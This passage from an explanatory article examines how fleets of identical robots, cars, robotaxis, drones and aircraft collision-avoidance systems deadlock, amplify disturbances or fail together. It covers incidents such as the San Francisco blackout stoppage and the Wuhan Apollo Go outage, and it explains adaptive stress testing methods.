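If the two robots have to swap places, each one's goal lies beyond the other on the same straight line. The first layer pushes each robot along the line towards the other, the second pushes it back, and nothing pushes it sideways. The robots slow down and stop at distance D, where the two pushes cancel. Grover and colleagues proved that this always happens if the goals are far enough apart, however strongly each robot is pulled towards its goal. Making one robot more aggressive therefore doesn't help. A difference between two controllers breaks a tie only if it acts in a useful direction, which here is sideways.

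Three small wheeled robots also got stuck in a laboratory experiment, and someone had to free them by hand. Random nudges can get robots out of a deadlock, but Grover and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee the robots will stay out. They instead proposed a procedure that uses the deadlock's geometry to free the robots, and demonstrated it with two and three robots.

In *LIVEPOINT*, Chen and Chandra (2025) simulated two quadrotor drones, each 20 centimetres across, in scenes with walls. The drones started equally far from either a doorway 30 centimetres wide or a crossing, and each method was run 50 times per scene. A controller that combined planning ahead with safety constraints collided in all 50 doorway runs and deadlocked in all 50 crossing runs. An adapted version of ORCA collided in all 100 runs, as did a learned planner that used the same neural network for both drones.

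The 50 runs probably provide less information than their number suggests. Every method either failed every time or succeeded every time, as one would expect if the runs were nearly identical. The scenes were also hard for reasons other than identical rules, since a drone also crashed in every run when the other drone followed a preprogrammed path.

Chen and Chandra's own method had no failures. It measures the angle between the direction to the other drone and their relative velocity, and treats an angle below 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) as a sign of impending deadlock. It then changes one drone's speed so that one is at least twice as fast as the other. If both drones have length l and are a distance d from the crossing point, the first must travel d + l to clear the point before the second has traveled d. The first must therefore be at least 1 + l/d times as fast, which gives the factor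 of two when d equals l. In the doorway, the first drone arrived after 9.1 seconds and the second after 11.7.

The two drones still needed some way to decide which should slow down. The simulation updated drone 1 before drone 2 in every cycle, and drone 2 gave way in both scenes. This fixed order seems to have broken the tie, much as an identity number would. Without the speed change, drones running the same controller collided every time.

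A rule that prevents collisions can still allow deadlock. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) describes a rule for robots that do not exchange messages. Each robot must always be able to brake to a stop in a straight line, and the others can work out its braking path from its position and velocity. At each time step along these paths, a plane halfway between the predicted positions of two robots divides the space between them, and each robot must stay on its own side. Schildbach proved that robots following this rule never collide, assuming perfect measurements, synchronised clocks and identical robots. In two simulated examples, the swarm moved smoothly through a constrained environment. However, the proof does not guarantee that robots reach their destinations, because robots that brake to a stop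 and never move again also obey the rule.

Interchangeable robots can swap goals instead of places. *RSC* (2026) uses this to resolve deadlocks in drone swarms that fly in formation. When a leader and its follower would each be closer to the other's target by a set margin, they exchange roles. The leader then waits before ordering another swap, so that the pair doesn't keep switching back and forth. Here too, an existing difference breaks the tie, since only the leader can order a swap. Two robotaxis with different passengers can't use this method because they can't exchange destinations.

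### Small errors that grow down the line

Cruise controllers in a line of cars can cause trouble by applying the same reaction again and again. This can happen without a tie, as each car sees a different situation because the one ahead has already reacted.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Suppose the car ahead slows from 50 to 44 miles per hour. The follower reacts a little late, so the gap becomes too short. To restore it, the follower has to drive slower than 44 for a while, and the third car then has to respond to a larger dip in speed than the second did. If each follower enlarges the dip by 10%, the twentieth follower's dip is 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times the lead car's, so a dip of 3 miles per hour grows to about 20. If each follower instead shrinks it by 10%, only about an eighth of the dip remains. Engineers call a line of cars string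 stable if disturbances do not grow as they travel along it, and string unstable if they can.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) asked *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* and found that none of those they tested were. They drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers behind a lead car for more than 1,200 miles in total. They couldn't see the manufacturers' code, so they fitted a simple equation to each car's behaviour:

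- acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

T is the time gap in seconds that the car tries to keep, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it responds to errors in distance and speed. The full version also includes a sensor delay. All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

A general stability condition in Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux's *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review of this research, helps to show by how much. Applied to the equation above without the delay, it becomes:

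- k₁ × T² + 2 × k₂ × T ≥ 2

For one full-size sedan at its shortest setting, k₁ is 0.052, k₂ is 0.338 and T is 0.82 seconds, so the left side is only 0.59. None of the fourteen combinations of car and setting exceeds 0.9. With the same k₁ and k₂, the sedan would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to satisfy the inequality. At 50 miles per hour, it would then follow about 64 metres behind the car ahead instead of 26. The international standard for ACC provides for time gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

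Gunter and colleagues then put seven of these sedans in a line behind an automated lead car, all at the shortest setting. The lead car braked from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each sedan slowed more than the one ahead of it, and the last fell below 25, the speed at which its cruise control switches off and the driver must take over. The dip grew from 6 miles per hour to 25 over the seven cars, an average increase of about 23% per car. The fitted equation predicted a smaller dip, so it may understate the instability.

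The same equation gave very different results for different cars. In simulation, one mid-size SUV at its shortest setting could not keep cruise control working in lines of more than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback managed lines of up to 15. Some lines ended in collisions, but the simulations did not include automatic emergency braking, which real cars have.

Other groups mostly got the same result in later tests. Korbmacher and colleagues report that five cars from four manufacturers were string unstable on a Swedish test track in 2020, with response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. Ten cars on a Hungarian track in 2021 were also unstable. In a 2019 experiment, seven cars drove almost 500 kilometres on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds fluctuated. The experiments suggest that longer time gaps help. Korbmacher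 and colleagues attribute the problem to manufacturers favouring comfort and smooth driving, which makes the systems slow to respond.

A string-unstable line of cars can still damp some disturbances. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, fitted the same kind of equation to a 2015 luxury electric car. Its cruise control was string unstable too, yet moderately long simulated lines damped some disturbances. A line of cars responds differently to slow and fast changes, and it is unstable if changes within even one range of frequencies grow. Identical cars are all most sensitive to the same range, so each one amplifies what the car ahead has already amplified.

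Human drivers also make traffic unstable. In a 2008 experiment, 22 people were supposed to drive around a circular track at a steady speed, but a traffic jam formed without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues say commercial cruise control might still do better than people, though they didn't test this. In a similar experiment with 21 cars, published in 2018, a single car with suitable automatic control and a long time gap was enough to calm most of the waves.

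Cars that exchange data by radio can react to more than the car directly ahead. Korbmacher and colleagues consider this the most effective solution in theory, but they are unsure when it will be common. Designers may prefer to use the advantage to shorten gaps. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) prioritizes small gaps over strict string stability and allows disturbances to grow. It simulates lines of 30 identical vehicles to find where the growth reaches the limits of what the cars can do, and uses the result to set a safe line length.

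## What has gone wrong in real fleets of identical vehicles?

Robotaxis that run identical software seem to have caused more trouble so far by stopping together than by hitting each other. In each incident, if a single vehicle alone in the same city on the same day would also have failed, the fleet only repeated one error. Otherwise, the copies must have affected each other.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

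A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the intersection for a reply.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the power outage to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

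Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, an average of about two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both confuse stops with cars when they describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

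The software could handle dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

That was still enough to get in the way of emergency services. SFCTA reports that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. The city's emergency managers called it 31 times, and one of their staff spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026.

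### How the queue overflows

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants answer specific questions but do not steer, and the car's software can reject their advice. The connection takes about 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so their distance from the car matters little compared with how many questions they can answer per minute.

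The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 400 cars in an area and 20 assistants free to help them. Each request takes a minute, so the assistants can answer 20 per minute. On a normal day, a moving car needs an answer every 40 minutes on average. That makes about 10 requests per minute, so about 10 cars are stopped at any moment while they get their answers. If the cars run into difficulties independently, 20 assistants look like more than enough, because more than 20 requests arrive in only about one minute out of 600.

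Then the lights go out, and each moving car needs an answer every 16 minutes. If all 400 cars kept moving, they would send 25 requests per minute, so a backlog builds up. It doesn't grow forever, because a standing car doesn't reach the next dark signal and sends no new requests. The backlog levels off when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer:

- moving cars ÷ 16 = 20, so 320 cars are moving and 80 are standing
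- average stop = 80 cars ÷ 20 answers per minute = 4 minutes

| A moving car needs an answer every | Requests per minute if all cars kept moving | Cars standing | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 10 | 10 | 1 minute |
| 16 minutes | 25 | 80 | 4 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 50 | 240 | 12 minutes |

From the first row to the second, demand rises 2.5-fold and the number of standing cars rises eightfold. Doubling the staff to 40 would reduce the middle row to about 24 standing cars and one-minute stops. The illustration leaves out how each standing car slows the traffic behind it.

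A single Waymo in the dark part of the city would presumably have received its answer promptly, as the cars did earlier in the afternoon. The delays that evening happened because the cars were competing for the same assistants, so they affected one another even though no car had to respond to another car's driving.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars themselves. That seems right for any one car, but the rule that a car waits for confirmation is part of the policy, and that rule didn't scale. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

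### Robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out another interaction visible in the pictures from that evening. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the jam could require freeing certain cars before others. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

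Suppose two Waymos are standing nose to tail and a remote assistant clears the rear one first. It can't move until the front car leaves, and by then the scene may have changed enough that it needs a new answer. Each wasted answer takes up assistants' time when they are busiest. If several cars block each other in a ring, like the four cars that all give way at a crossing, there may be no good order in which to clear them until one backs up.

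Smith had also seen companies sort and assign requests poorly, and thought this could make delays keep growing beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Smith was openly speculating about Waymo, both on this point and in suggesting that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's figures fit a backlog better than rejected advice, since nearly all of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves.

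### What Waymo changed

Waymo's fix mostly reduces the number of requests for remote assistance. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests at dark signals. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, went further at the March hearing, saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This moves the fleet back towards the first row of the table above. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which should let them act before the backlog builds.

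The drawback is that no human now checks the crossing, so if the software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, every car can make the same mistake. In December, police were directing traffic by hand at some of the intersections. The fleet-wide recall of November 2026 covered cars that failed to stay stopped at an officer's hand signal. There is no indication that the blackout repair caused this defect, but a car that crosses dark intersections more decisively needs to be good at detecting officers directing traffic there.

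The company told the supervisors that it had improved its ability to bring in more staff during major incidents but gave no numbers, KQED reported. From July 2026, a state law required operators to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

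Fleet size matters here mainly because of its effect on traffic. A fleet of 100 cars with five assistants would have the same proportion of its cars stopped as the 400-car fleet in the illustration, but a city can work around 20 stopped cars much more easily than 80.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether other operators could cope with a similar surge. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Aurora, 14 questions about how their remote assistance works.

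### The Fourth of July jam

San Francisco had another mass stoppage seven months later. Crowds leaving the fireworks on 4 July 2026 filled the streets, and some of Waymo's electric cars sat in the traffic until their batteries ran out. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that stayed put for up to 20 minutes, some in the middle of crowded intersections. Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to get into the jam and remove them. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic.

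It's less clear than in December that the copies affected each other. Any electric car can run out of charge if it starts the evening with little and then waits for hours. But a Waymo that has run out lengthens the jam, and a longer jam drains the other Waymos. To tell how much this contributed, we would need to know how many cars ran out, in what order, and how much charge each had when the traffic stopped. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called for an account of the December stoppage, sent a letter of inquiry about this one too, according to KQED.

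In unrelated incidents over the same weekend, two Waymos mistakenly drove over lit fireworks and caught fire. One had a passenger, who got out unhurt.

### When the link fails

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, 80 to 100 cars were stranded on ring roads and other main roads, and several vehicles behind them ran into stopped cars. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists 100 or more stopped cars. Police said there were no injuries.

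The cars reportedly lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and their software responded with a "minimal risk" strategy, which here meant stopping where they were. The cause is not officially settled. Police made a preliminary finding of a system fault, but Baidu had still not published the details by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the reported cause is right, each car in Wuhan stopped because it had lost its own connection, and a single robotaxi would have stopped just the same. In San Francisco, the cars still had a connection, but too many were waiting for the same people. The common cause in Wuhan stopped a hundred cars at once. They didn't need to interact for the result to be much worse than the same number of separate breakdowns spread over a year, because a city can tow away one car at a time without closing a ring road.

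Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a single car with a problem, but it is much riskier on an elevated ring road, where following drivers don't expect a stationary car and passengers can't simply walk away. 凤凰网科技 reported that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours and got no help through the emergency button or the phone on the rear screen. Another passenger, quoted by FintecDaily, used the emergency button to reach customer service within about ten seconds and was told there was a network fault. An overloaded help desk would explain the difference, though no one seems to have confirmed this.

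Baidu suspended its service across Wuhan the next day. Users could call cars again in some outlying districts from August. The effect went beyond Wuhan. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months and resumed them in July.

A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre using its own onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The link could still fail for every car at once, but a hundred cars would then each look for a safe place to stop. That would be an improvement, although they might all choose the same hard shoulder.

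Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, had similar trouble earlier on a smaller scale. In June 2022 more than a dozen of its cars stopped together near one San Francisco intersection, and staff had to come and move them. In August 2023 about ten stopped in the North Beach district. Cruise blamed a music festival elsewhere in the city, where the crowd's phones had overloaded the mobile network.

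### The same mistake, several times

The simplest example of a repeated error happened in Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymos hit the same towed pickup truck. The pickup was facing backwards and hung at an angle behind the tow truck, partly across another lane. The tow truck drove on after the first collision, and a second Waymo hit the pickup a few minutes later. The collisions caused only minor damage. Waymo filed a recall in February 2024, after it had fixed the software.

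A few minutes is far too short to repair and test driving software, but it might be long enough to warn all nearby cars to keep away from that tow truck. A fleet with a common operator can in principle do this, and the new ability to mark a blackout region is a step toward it.

Withdrawing the whole fleet from one type of road is a cruder version of the same idea. When every car has the same defect, the operator has to avoid the situations that trigger it until a repair is ready. In November 2026 California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then stopped using interstates nationwide, two days before it announced the recall over closed lanes and hand signals. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that the recall is a software update, so the cars stayed in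 service on other roads.

Queues of Waymos behind one obstacle are harder to classify. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026), from mid-November 2026, describes a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and the cars would not cross the double solid line to get past it. The first car would have waited there even if it had been alone. Some human drivers would have crossed the line after a minute or two, rightly or not, but none of the Waymos did, so the queue grew. In mixed traffic, the same first car might still have been stuck, but drivers behind it could have gone around both it and the van.

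The only evidence for this is one video and a blogger's interpretation of it, and the video alone can't show how long the cars waited or how the queue formed.

The cause of a stoppage in spring 2026 is even less clear. A woman filmed herself stuck behind two Waymos that stood at a traffic light for 50 minutes, through ten green phases, until she called the police. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reported that the video had more than 4.3 million views. If the cars were side by side, each may have had its own fault, or both may have lost something they shared. If one was behind the other, the second may have been working correctly and waiting for the first to move. The cars' logs would show which of these happened, but a video filmed from behind doesn't.

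### Copies that respond to each other

The best-known case of Waymo's cars reacting directly to each other was a nuisance rather than a danger. In the summer of 2024, people living next to one of the company's parking lots in San Francisco heard the cars honking at each other in the middle of the night. Waymo had recently taught its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them and came too close. Waymo said the feature worked well in the city, but it hadn't expected the cars to honk so often in its own lots, and it updated the software.

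A single Waymo in the lot would have parked without honking. On the street, the cars had mostly encountered human drivers, who only occasionally back towards a robotaxi. In the lot, nearly every vehicle ran the same software and many were reversing into spaces, so a rare event became routine. Even extensive driving among humans would not have shown how often this happens. Oscillations and deadlocks among identical robots arise from the same combination, a rule for reacting to others in a place where all the others follow it too. Here the result was only noise, and the cars had no trouble parking.

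### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, identical drones hit each other during a show over Lake Eola in Orlando. The company Sky Elements was flying 500 of them, each weighing about one kilogram. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, about five drones had not accepted their launch data during preparation. The crew restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still showed a problem, while everything else showed green.

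The drones did not rise in even layers as planned. As they moved to the first picture of the show, they shifted position and height, and some collided. Many drones fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. Nearly 50 drones, about a tenth of the fleet, appear to have been affected, based on the number recovered and the five believed lost in the lake.

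The crew found that they had not sent the file containing the final flight paths. A review of the drones' logs also showed that the whole show had been rotated 7 degrees, which put the geofence, the software boundary around the flying area, too close to the audience. The fence was set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

The missing file is the more likely cause of the collisions. Drones in such shows generally follow a plan that keeps them apart and don't detect and avoid each other, so each one depends on the others being where the plan puts them. The rotation alone shouldn't make drones in the air collide, because turning every flight path by the same angle around the same point doesn't change the distances between them. It does move the drones relative to the crowd, and one that is 100 metres from the centre of the rotation ends up about 12 metres from where it should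 be.

The Orlando collisions therefore involved both a common cause and interaction between drones. A mistake in preparing the whole fleet triggered them, but a single drone with the wrong flight path would have flown a strange route and landed. The drones collided because others were also off their intended paths.

The pilot let the rest of the show continue, judging that this was safer for the audience than going through the several steps needed to pause it and bring the drones back. The remaining drones landed without further trouble. Stopping a whole fleet isn't always the safe response, and it wasn't on Wuhan's ring roads either.

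Sky Elements' list of safety measures included more time on site before a show, additional training for pilots, and a call to the chief pilot or a deputy to verify that the crew had completed every step. It proposed no change to the drones' software. The measures address the missing file but wouldn't help drones that stray from the plan for another reason.

### False alerts near Washington

The false TCAS alerts near Reagan National Airport in March 2025 involved aircraft from different operators, including the US Coast Guard. Flying magazine reported that several crews received the alerts while approaching runway 19 along the river, when an aircraft is low and the pilots are busy.

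The accounts differ about which agency's equipment was responsible but agree that the FAA had tried to prevent the problem. House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote that the FAA had approved the counter-drone system for a specific frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, and had received no notice that the system was being switched on. Senator Ted Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* that the FAA had warned the Navy and the Secret Service against using the band that TCAS uses.

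These alerts were a common-cause failure that did not involve interaction between aircraft. Interference that can produce a false intruder on one aircraft can do the same on others, whether or not another TCAS unit is nearby. The coordination messages did not help, because there was no second aircraft to coordinate with.

An airline also has fewer ways to respond than a robotaxi company. Waymo can send its cars information about a blackout or keep them off a freeway within hours. The TCAS units belong to many operators, and no one can send them all a warning to distrust alerts on one approach. Such a warning might also have been unwise, because five weeks earlier an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

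## How does stress testing search for failures when no actor is an enemy?

Neighbours discovered the honking in Waymo's parking lot, and the Orlando drones collided in front of an audience. Engineers would rather find such failures in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. The obvious method, simulating random encounters and counting the failures, can take far too long because mature systems fail so rarely.

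Katz and colleagues give the example of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with a probability of one in a billion per encounter. A billion simulated encounters would produce one NMAC on average, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none. To estimate the probability to within about 10%, testers would need roughly 100 NMACs, and therefore about 100 billion encounters.

To cut this down, testers usually simulate only encounters in which the aircraft come fairly close to each other. Lee and colleagues cite an NMAC probability of about 1 in 5,700 for ACAS X in one set of nearly six million encounters. Testers can also use importance sampling, which means making dangerous events artificially common and correcting for this afterwards. If a sharp turn happens in one encounter in 1,000 but the simulator puts it in half of them, each NMAC that follows such a turn counts as 1/500 of an NMAC. Katz and colleagues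 say the hard part is deciding how to skew the encounters.

These methods estimate how often a system fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes this task from finding any failure and from finding the most likely one. Engineers can't tell from an average rate what to repair, so they also need examples of failures, preferably plausible ones.

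A guided search can find NMACs much faster than random simulation. If an NMAC happens only when a pilot makes one particular choice out of 20 equally likely ones in each of seven successive seconds, random simulation would need 20^7, or about 1.3 billion, runs on average to find it. A search that got feedback after each second on whether the choice was right would need at most 140 tries. Real simulators give much less precise feedback, but Lee and colleagues showed that it can be enough to find NMACs when random simulation finds none in the same computing time.

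### The most likely path to a failure

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, introduced a search of this kind and tried it on a prototype collision avoidance system. Adaptive stress testing (AST) needs a simulator that contains the system under test, which is the software whose failures the tester wants to find, and its environment, which includes the pilots, the weather and aircraft motion.

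Simulated time advances in steps, which last one second in the aircraft tests. At each step, the system under test observes the environment and acts, and chance events called disturbances, such as gusts, also occur. The tester supplies the probabilities of these disturbances from data or expert judgement and defines what counts as a failure, in this case an NMAC.

A simulated encounter therefore contains a sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the probability of each can depend on the situation s at that moment. AST looks for the sequence that maximises

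- p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)

subject to the condition that the final situation, sₙ, is a failure. Without that condition, the answer would simply be an uneventful flight.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves its choices by trial and error to collect more reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward for each step as follows:

- if the encounter ends in a failure: a fixed bonus, which can be zero
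- if the encounter ends without a failure: −d, where d is the miss distance
- at every earlier step: log p(x | s)

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) explains why the search uses logarithms. The sum of the logarithms of the probabilities equals the logarithm of their product, so the path with the highest sum also has the highest product. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one.

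In an example with made-up numbers, a pilot flies for ten seconds. Each second, the pilot flies straight on with probability 0.9, manoeuvres gently with probability 0.09, or manoeuvres abruptly with probability 0.01. The bonus is zero and the miss distance is in feet.

| What the pilot does in ten seconds | Sum of log-probabilities | How the encounter ends | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manoeuvre | −1.1 | Aircraft pass 600 feet apart | −601.1 |
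| One gentle manoeuvre | −3.4 | Aircraft pass 520 feet apart | −523.4 |
| Three gentle manoeuvres | −8.0 | NMAC | −8.0 |
| One abrupt manoeuvre | −5.6 | NMAC | −5.6 |

The search first finds that gentle manoeuvres bring the aircraft closer together, then finds a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and then looks for a more likely one. One abrupt manoeuvre is about 11 times as likely as three gentle ones.

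If the tester measured the miss distance in nautical miles, the uneventful flight would score about −1.2, higher than both NMACs. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough gap between the bonus and the miss-distance penalty. Koren and colleagues add a fixed penalty for ending without a failure, which is 10,000 in one of their test problems.

AST finds the single most likely path to failure, which may not belong to the most likely type of failure. Suppose one type can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, and another can happen in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. The second type is 100 times as likely overall, but AST would still return the first. Lee and colleagues' objective also leaves out the probability of the starting position, which they fix before the search begins. And because pilots' commands vary continuously, the factors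 in the product are probability densities. The product can rank paths from the same start, but it isn't the probability of an NMAC.

### Searching a closed box

The FAA gave Lee and colleagues the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program. It kept information in memory from one second to the next, and they couldn't access that memory. The search therefore couldn't save an interesting moment and return to it, as a chess program can return to a position.

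Lee and colleagues got around this by controlling the simulator's seed, the starting value that determines its sequence of random numbers. At each step, the search passes a seed to the simulator, which uses it to draw disturbances from its own probability model and advances the encounter by one second. The simulator then returns the likelihood of those disturbances, the miss distance, and whether a failure has occurred. To get back to second 12, the search resets the simulator and replays the first 12 seeds.

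Engineers can therefore replay an NMAC from its list of seeds as often as they like. The tester only needs to reset the simulator, advance it one step, and check whether the encounter has ended, and does not need access to the internals of the software under test.

The drawback is that seeds have no meaningful order. Seed 42 doesn't produce a slightly sharper turn than seed 41, so the search can't fine-tune a promising disturbance and can only keep it or draw another. Testers with more access can let the search set the disturbances directly, which the documentation of the AdaStress software on JuliaHub calls a grey-box simulation. In one of Koren and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a crosswalk and the search controls the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors.

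Lee and colleagues choose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible encounters. The root is the starting situation and each branch is a seed. In each round, the search follows existing branches, choosing them by their average reward plus a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and occasionally adds a new seed. The number of seeds it may try at a point grows more slowly than the number of visits to that point (with Lee and colleagues' settings, 100 visits allow about 25 seeds), so it returns to old branches often enough to estimate their average rewards. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and uses the resulting reward to update the averages along the path. In the two-aircraft tests, the search ran 2,000 rounds of at most 50 steps for each starting situation and kept the best path it found.

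Because the method needs little from the software, engineers have applied it beyond airliners. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* uses it on a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems. Katz and colleagues also list flight management systems, driverless cars and large language models as applications.

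### When every aircraft carries the system under test

In Lee and colleagues' simulator, each aircraft has its own sensors, pilot, flight dynamics and running copy of the ACAS X program. The copies exchange coordination messages, as they would in flight. The search chooses only what each pilot would do without an advisory: how fast to climb or descend, how fast to turn, and whether to speed up or slow down. The probabilities of these choices come from a model fitted to US radar data. The search can't change an advisory, block a message or make a pilot disobey.

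When a resolution advisory (RA) appears, the pilot continues as intended for five seconds and then follows it exactly. The pilot responds to later changes in the advisory after three seconds. Once the pilot is following the advisory, the search can no longer vary vertical movement, but turns and airspeed remain random. Lee and colleagues kept the delays fixed and the sensors free of noise, although the method would allow the search to vary both.

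In the three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft started at equal angles on a circle and flew towards its centre. Without intervention, their paths would cross after about 40 seconds. Every aircraft again carried ACAS X, so the search could test how messages designed for pairs of aircraft work among three.

Lee and colleagues call the search an adversary, but it is more constrained than an enemy pilot. It can make one aircraft dive at the other only if the pilot model could produce that dive, and the less likely the dive is, the more reward the search loses.

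Running copies of the same software also changes which failures carry a small penalty in the search. Suppose one pilot begins a slight descent just before an alert. This may change the sense that the software on board selects, which changes its message to the other aircraft and therefore that aircraft's advisory. The search penalises the slight descent but not the two manoeuvres that the copies then order, because the software produces them automatically. If the second aircraft were an ordinary random intruder, the search would penalise its harmful manoeuvre as well. AST therefore tends to favour failures that the software itself largely causes, provided that such failures exist.

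Stress testing can still return a collision that no software could have prevented, such as one caused by a violent last-second manoeuvre. Lee and colleagues filter out some of these by running two simulators side by side with the same seeds. In one, both aircraft carry the system under test, and in the other, both carry a comparison system such as TCAS. The search earns reward when the first pair has a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and the second doesn't. It loses reward when the second pair has one, so it gains nothing from an unavoidable collision. Both simulators apply the same disturbances until the two systems act differently, after which each draws disturbances that are plausible in its own situation.

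### Giving some aircraft to an opponent

Other tests do use an opponent. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, by Guo, Brittain and Wei, presents a framework called Multi-Agent Hybrid Adaptive Stress Testing (MAHAST). It tests a neural network that keeps aircraft apart. In each test, 30 airliners of the same type enter airspace with two crossing routes, at intervals of four to six minutes. The aircraft can't leave their routes, so the network can separate them only by ordering speed changes.

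MAHAST's dynamic solver takes over one, two or five of the aircraft as hostile actors. Every 12 seconds, it makes each one slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. It earns the full reward when a hostile aircraft comes within three nautical miles of another aircraft, and a partial reward at distances between three and ten. A single neural network learns from the experience of all the hostile aircraft, and each then flies with a copy of it. During training, the aircraft swap roles at random so that the solver doesn't learn only one fixed order of hostile and non-hostile aircraft.

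This reward has no term for likelihood. A long series of speed changes that keeps closing in on another aircraft costs the solver no more than a harmless one. A conflict between two hostile aircraft also earns the full reward, although the system under test flies neither of them. (Guo and colleagues count such conflicts separately.)

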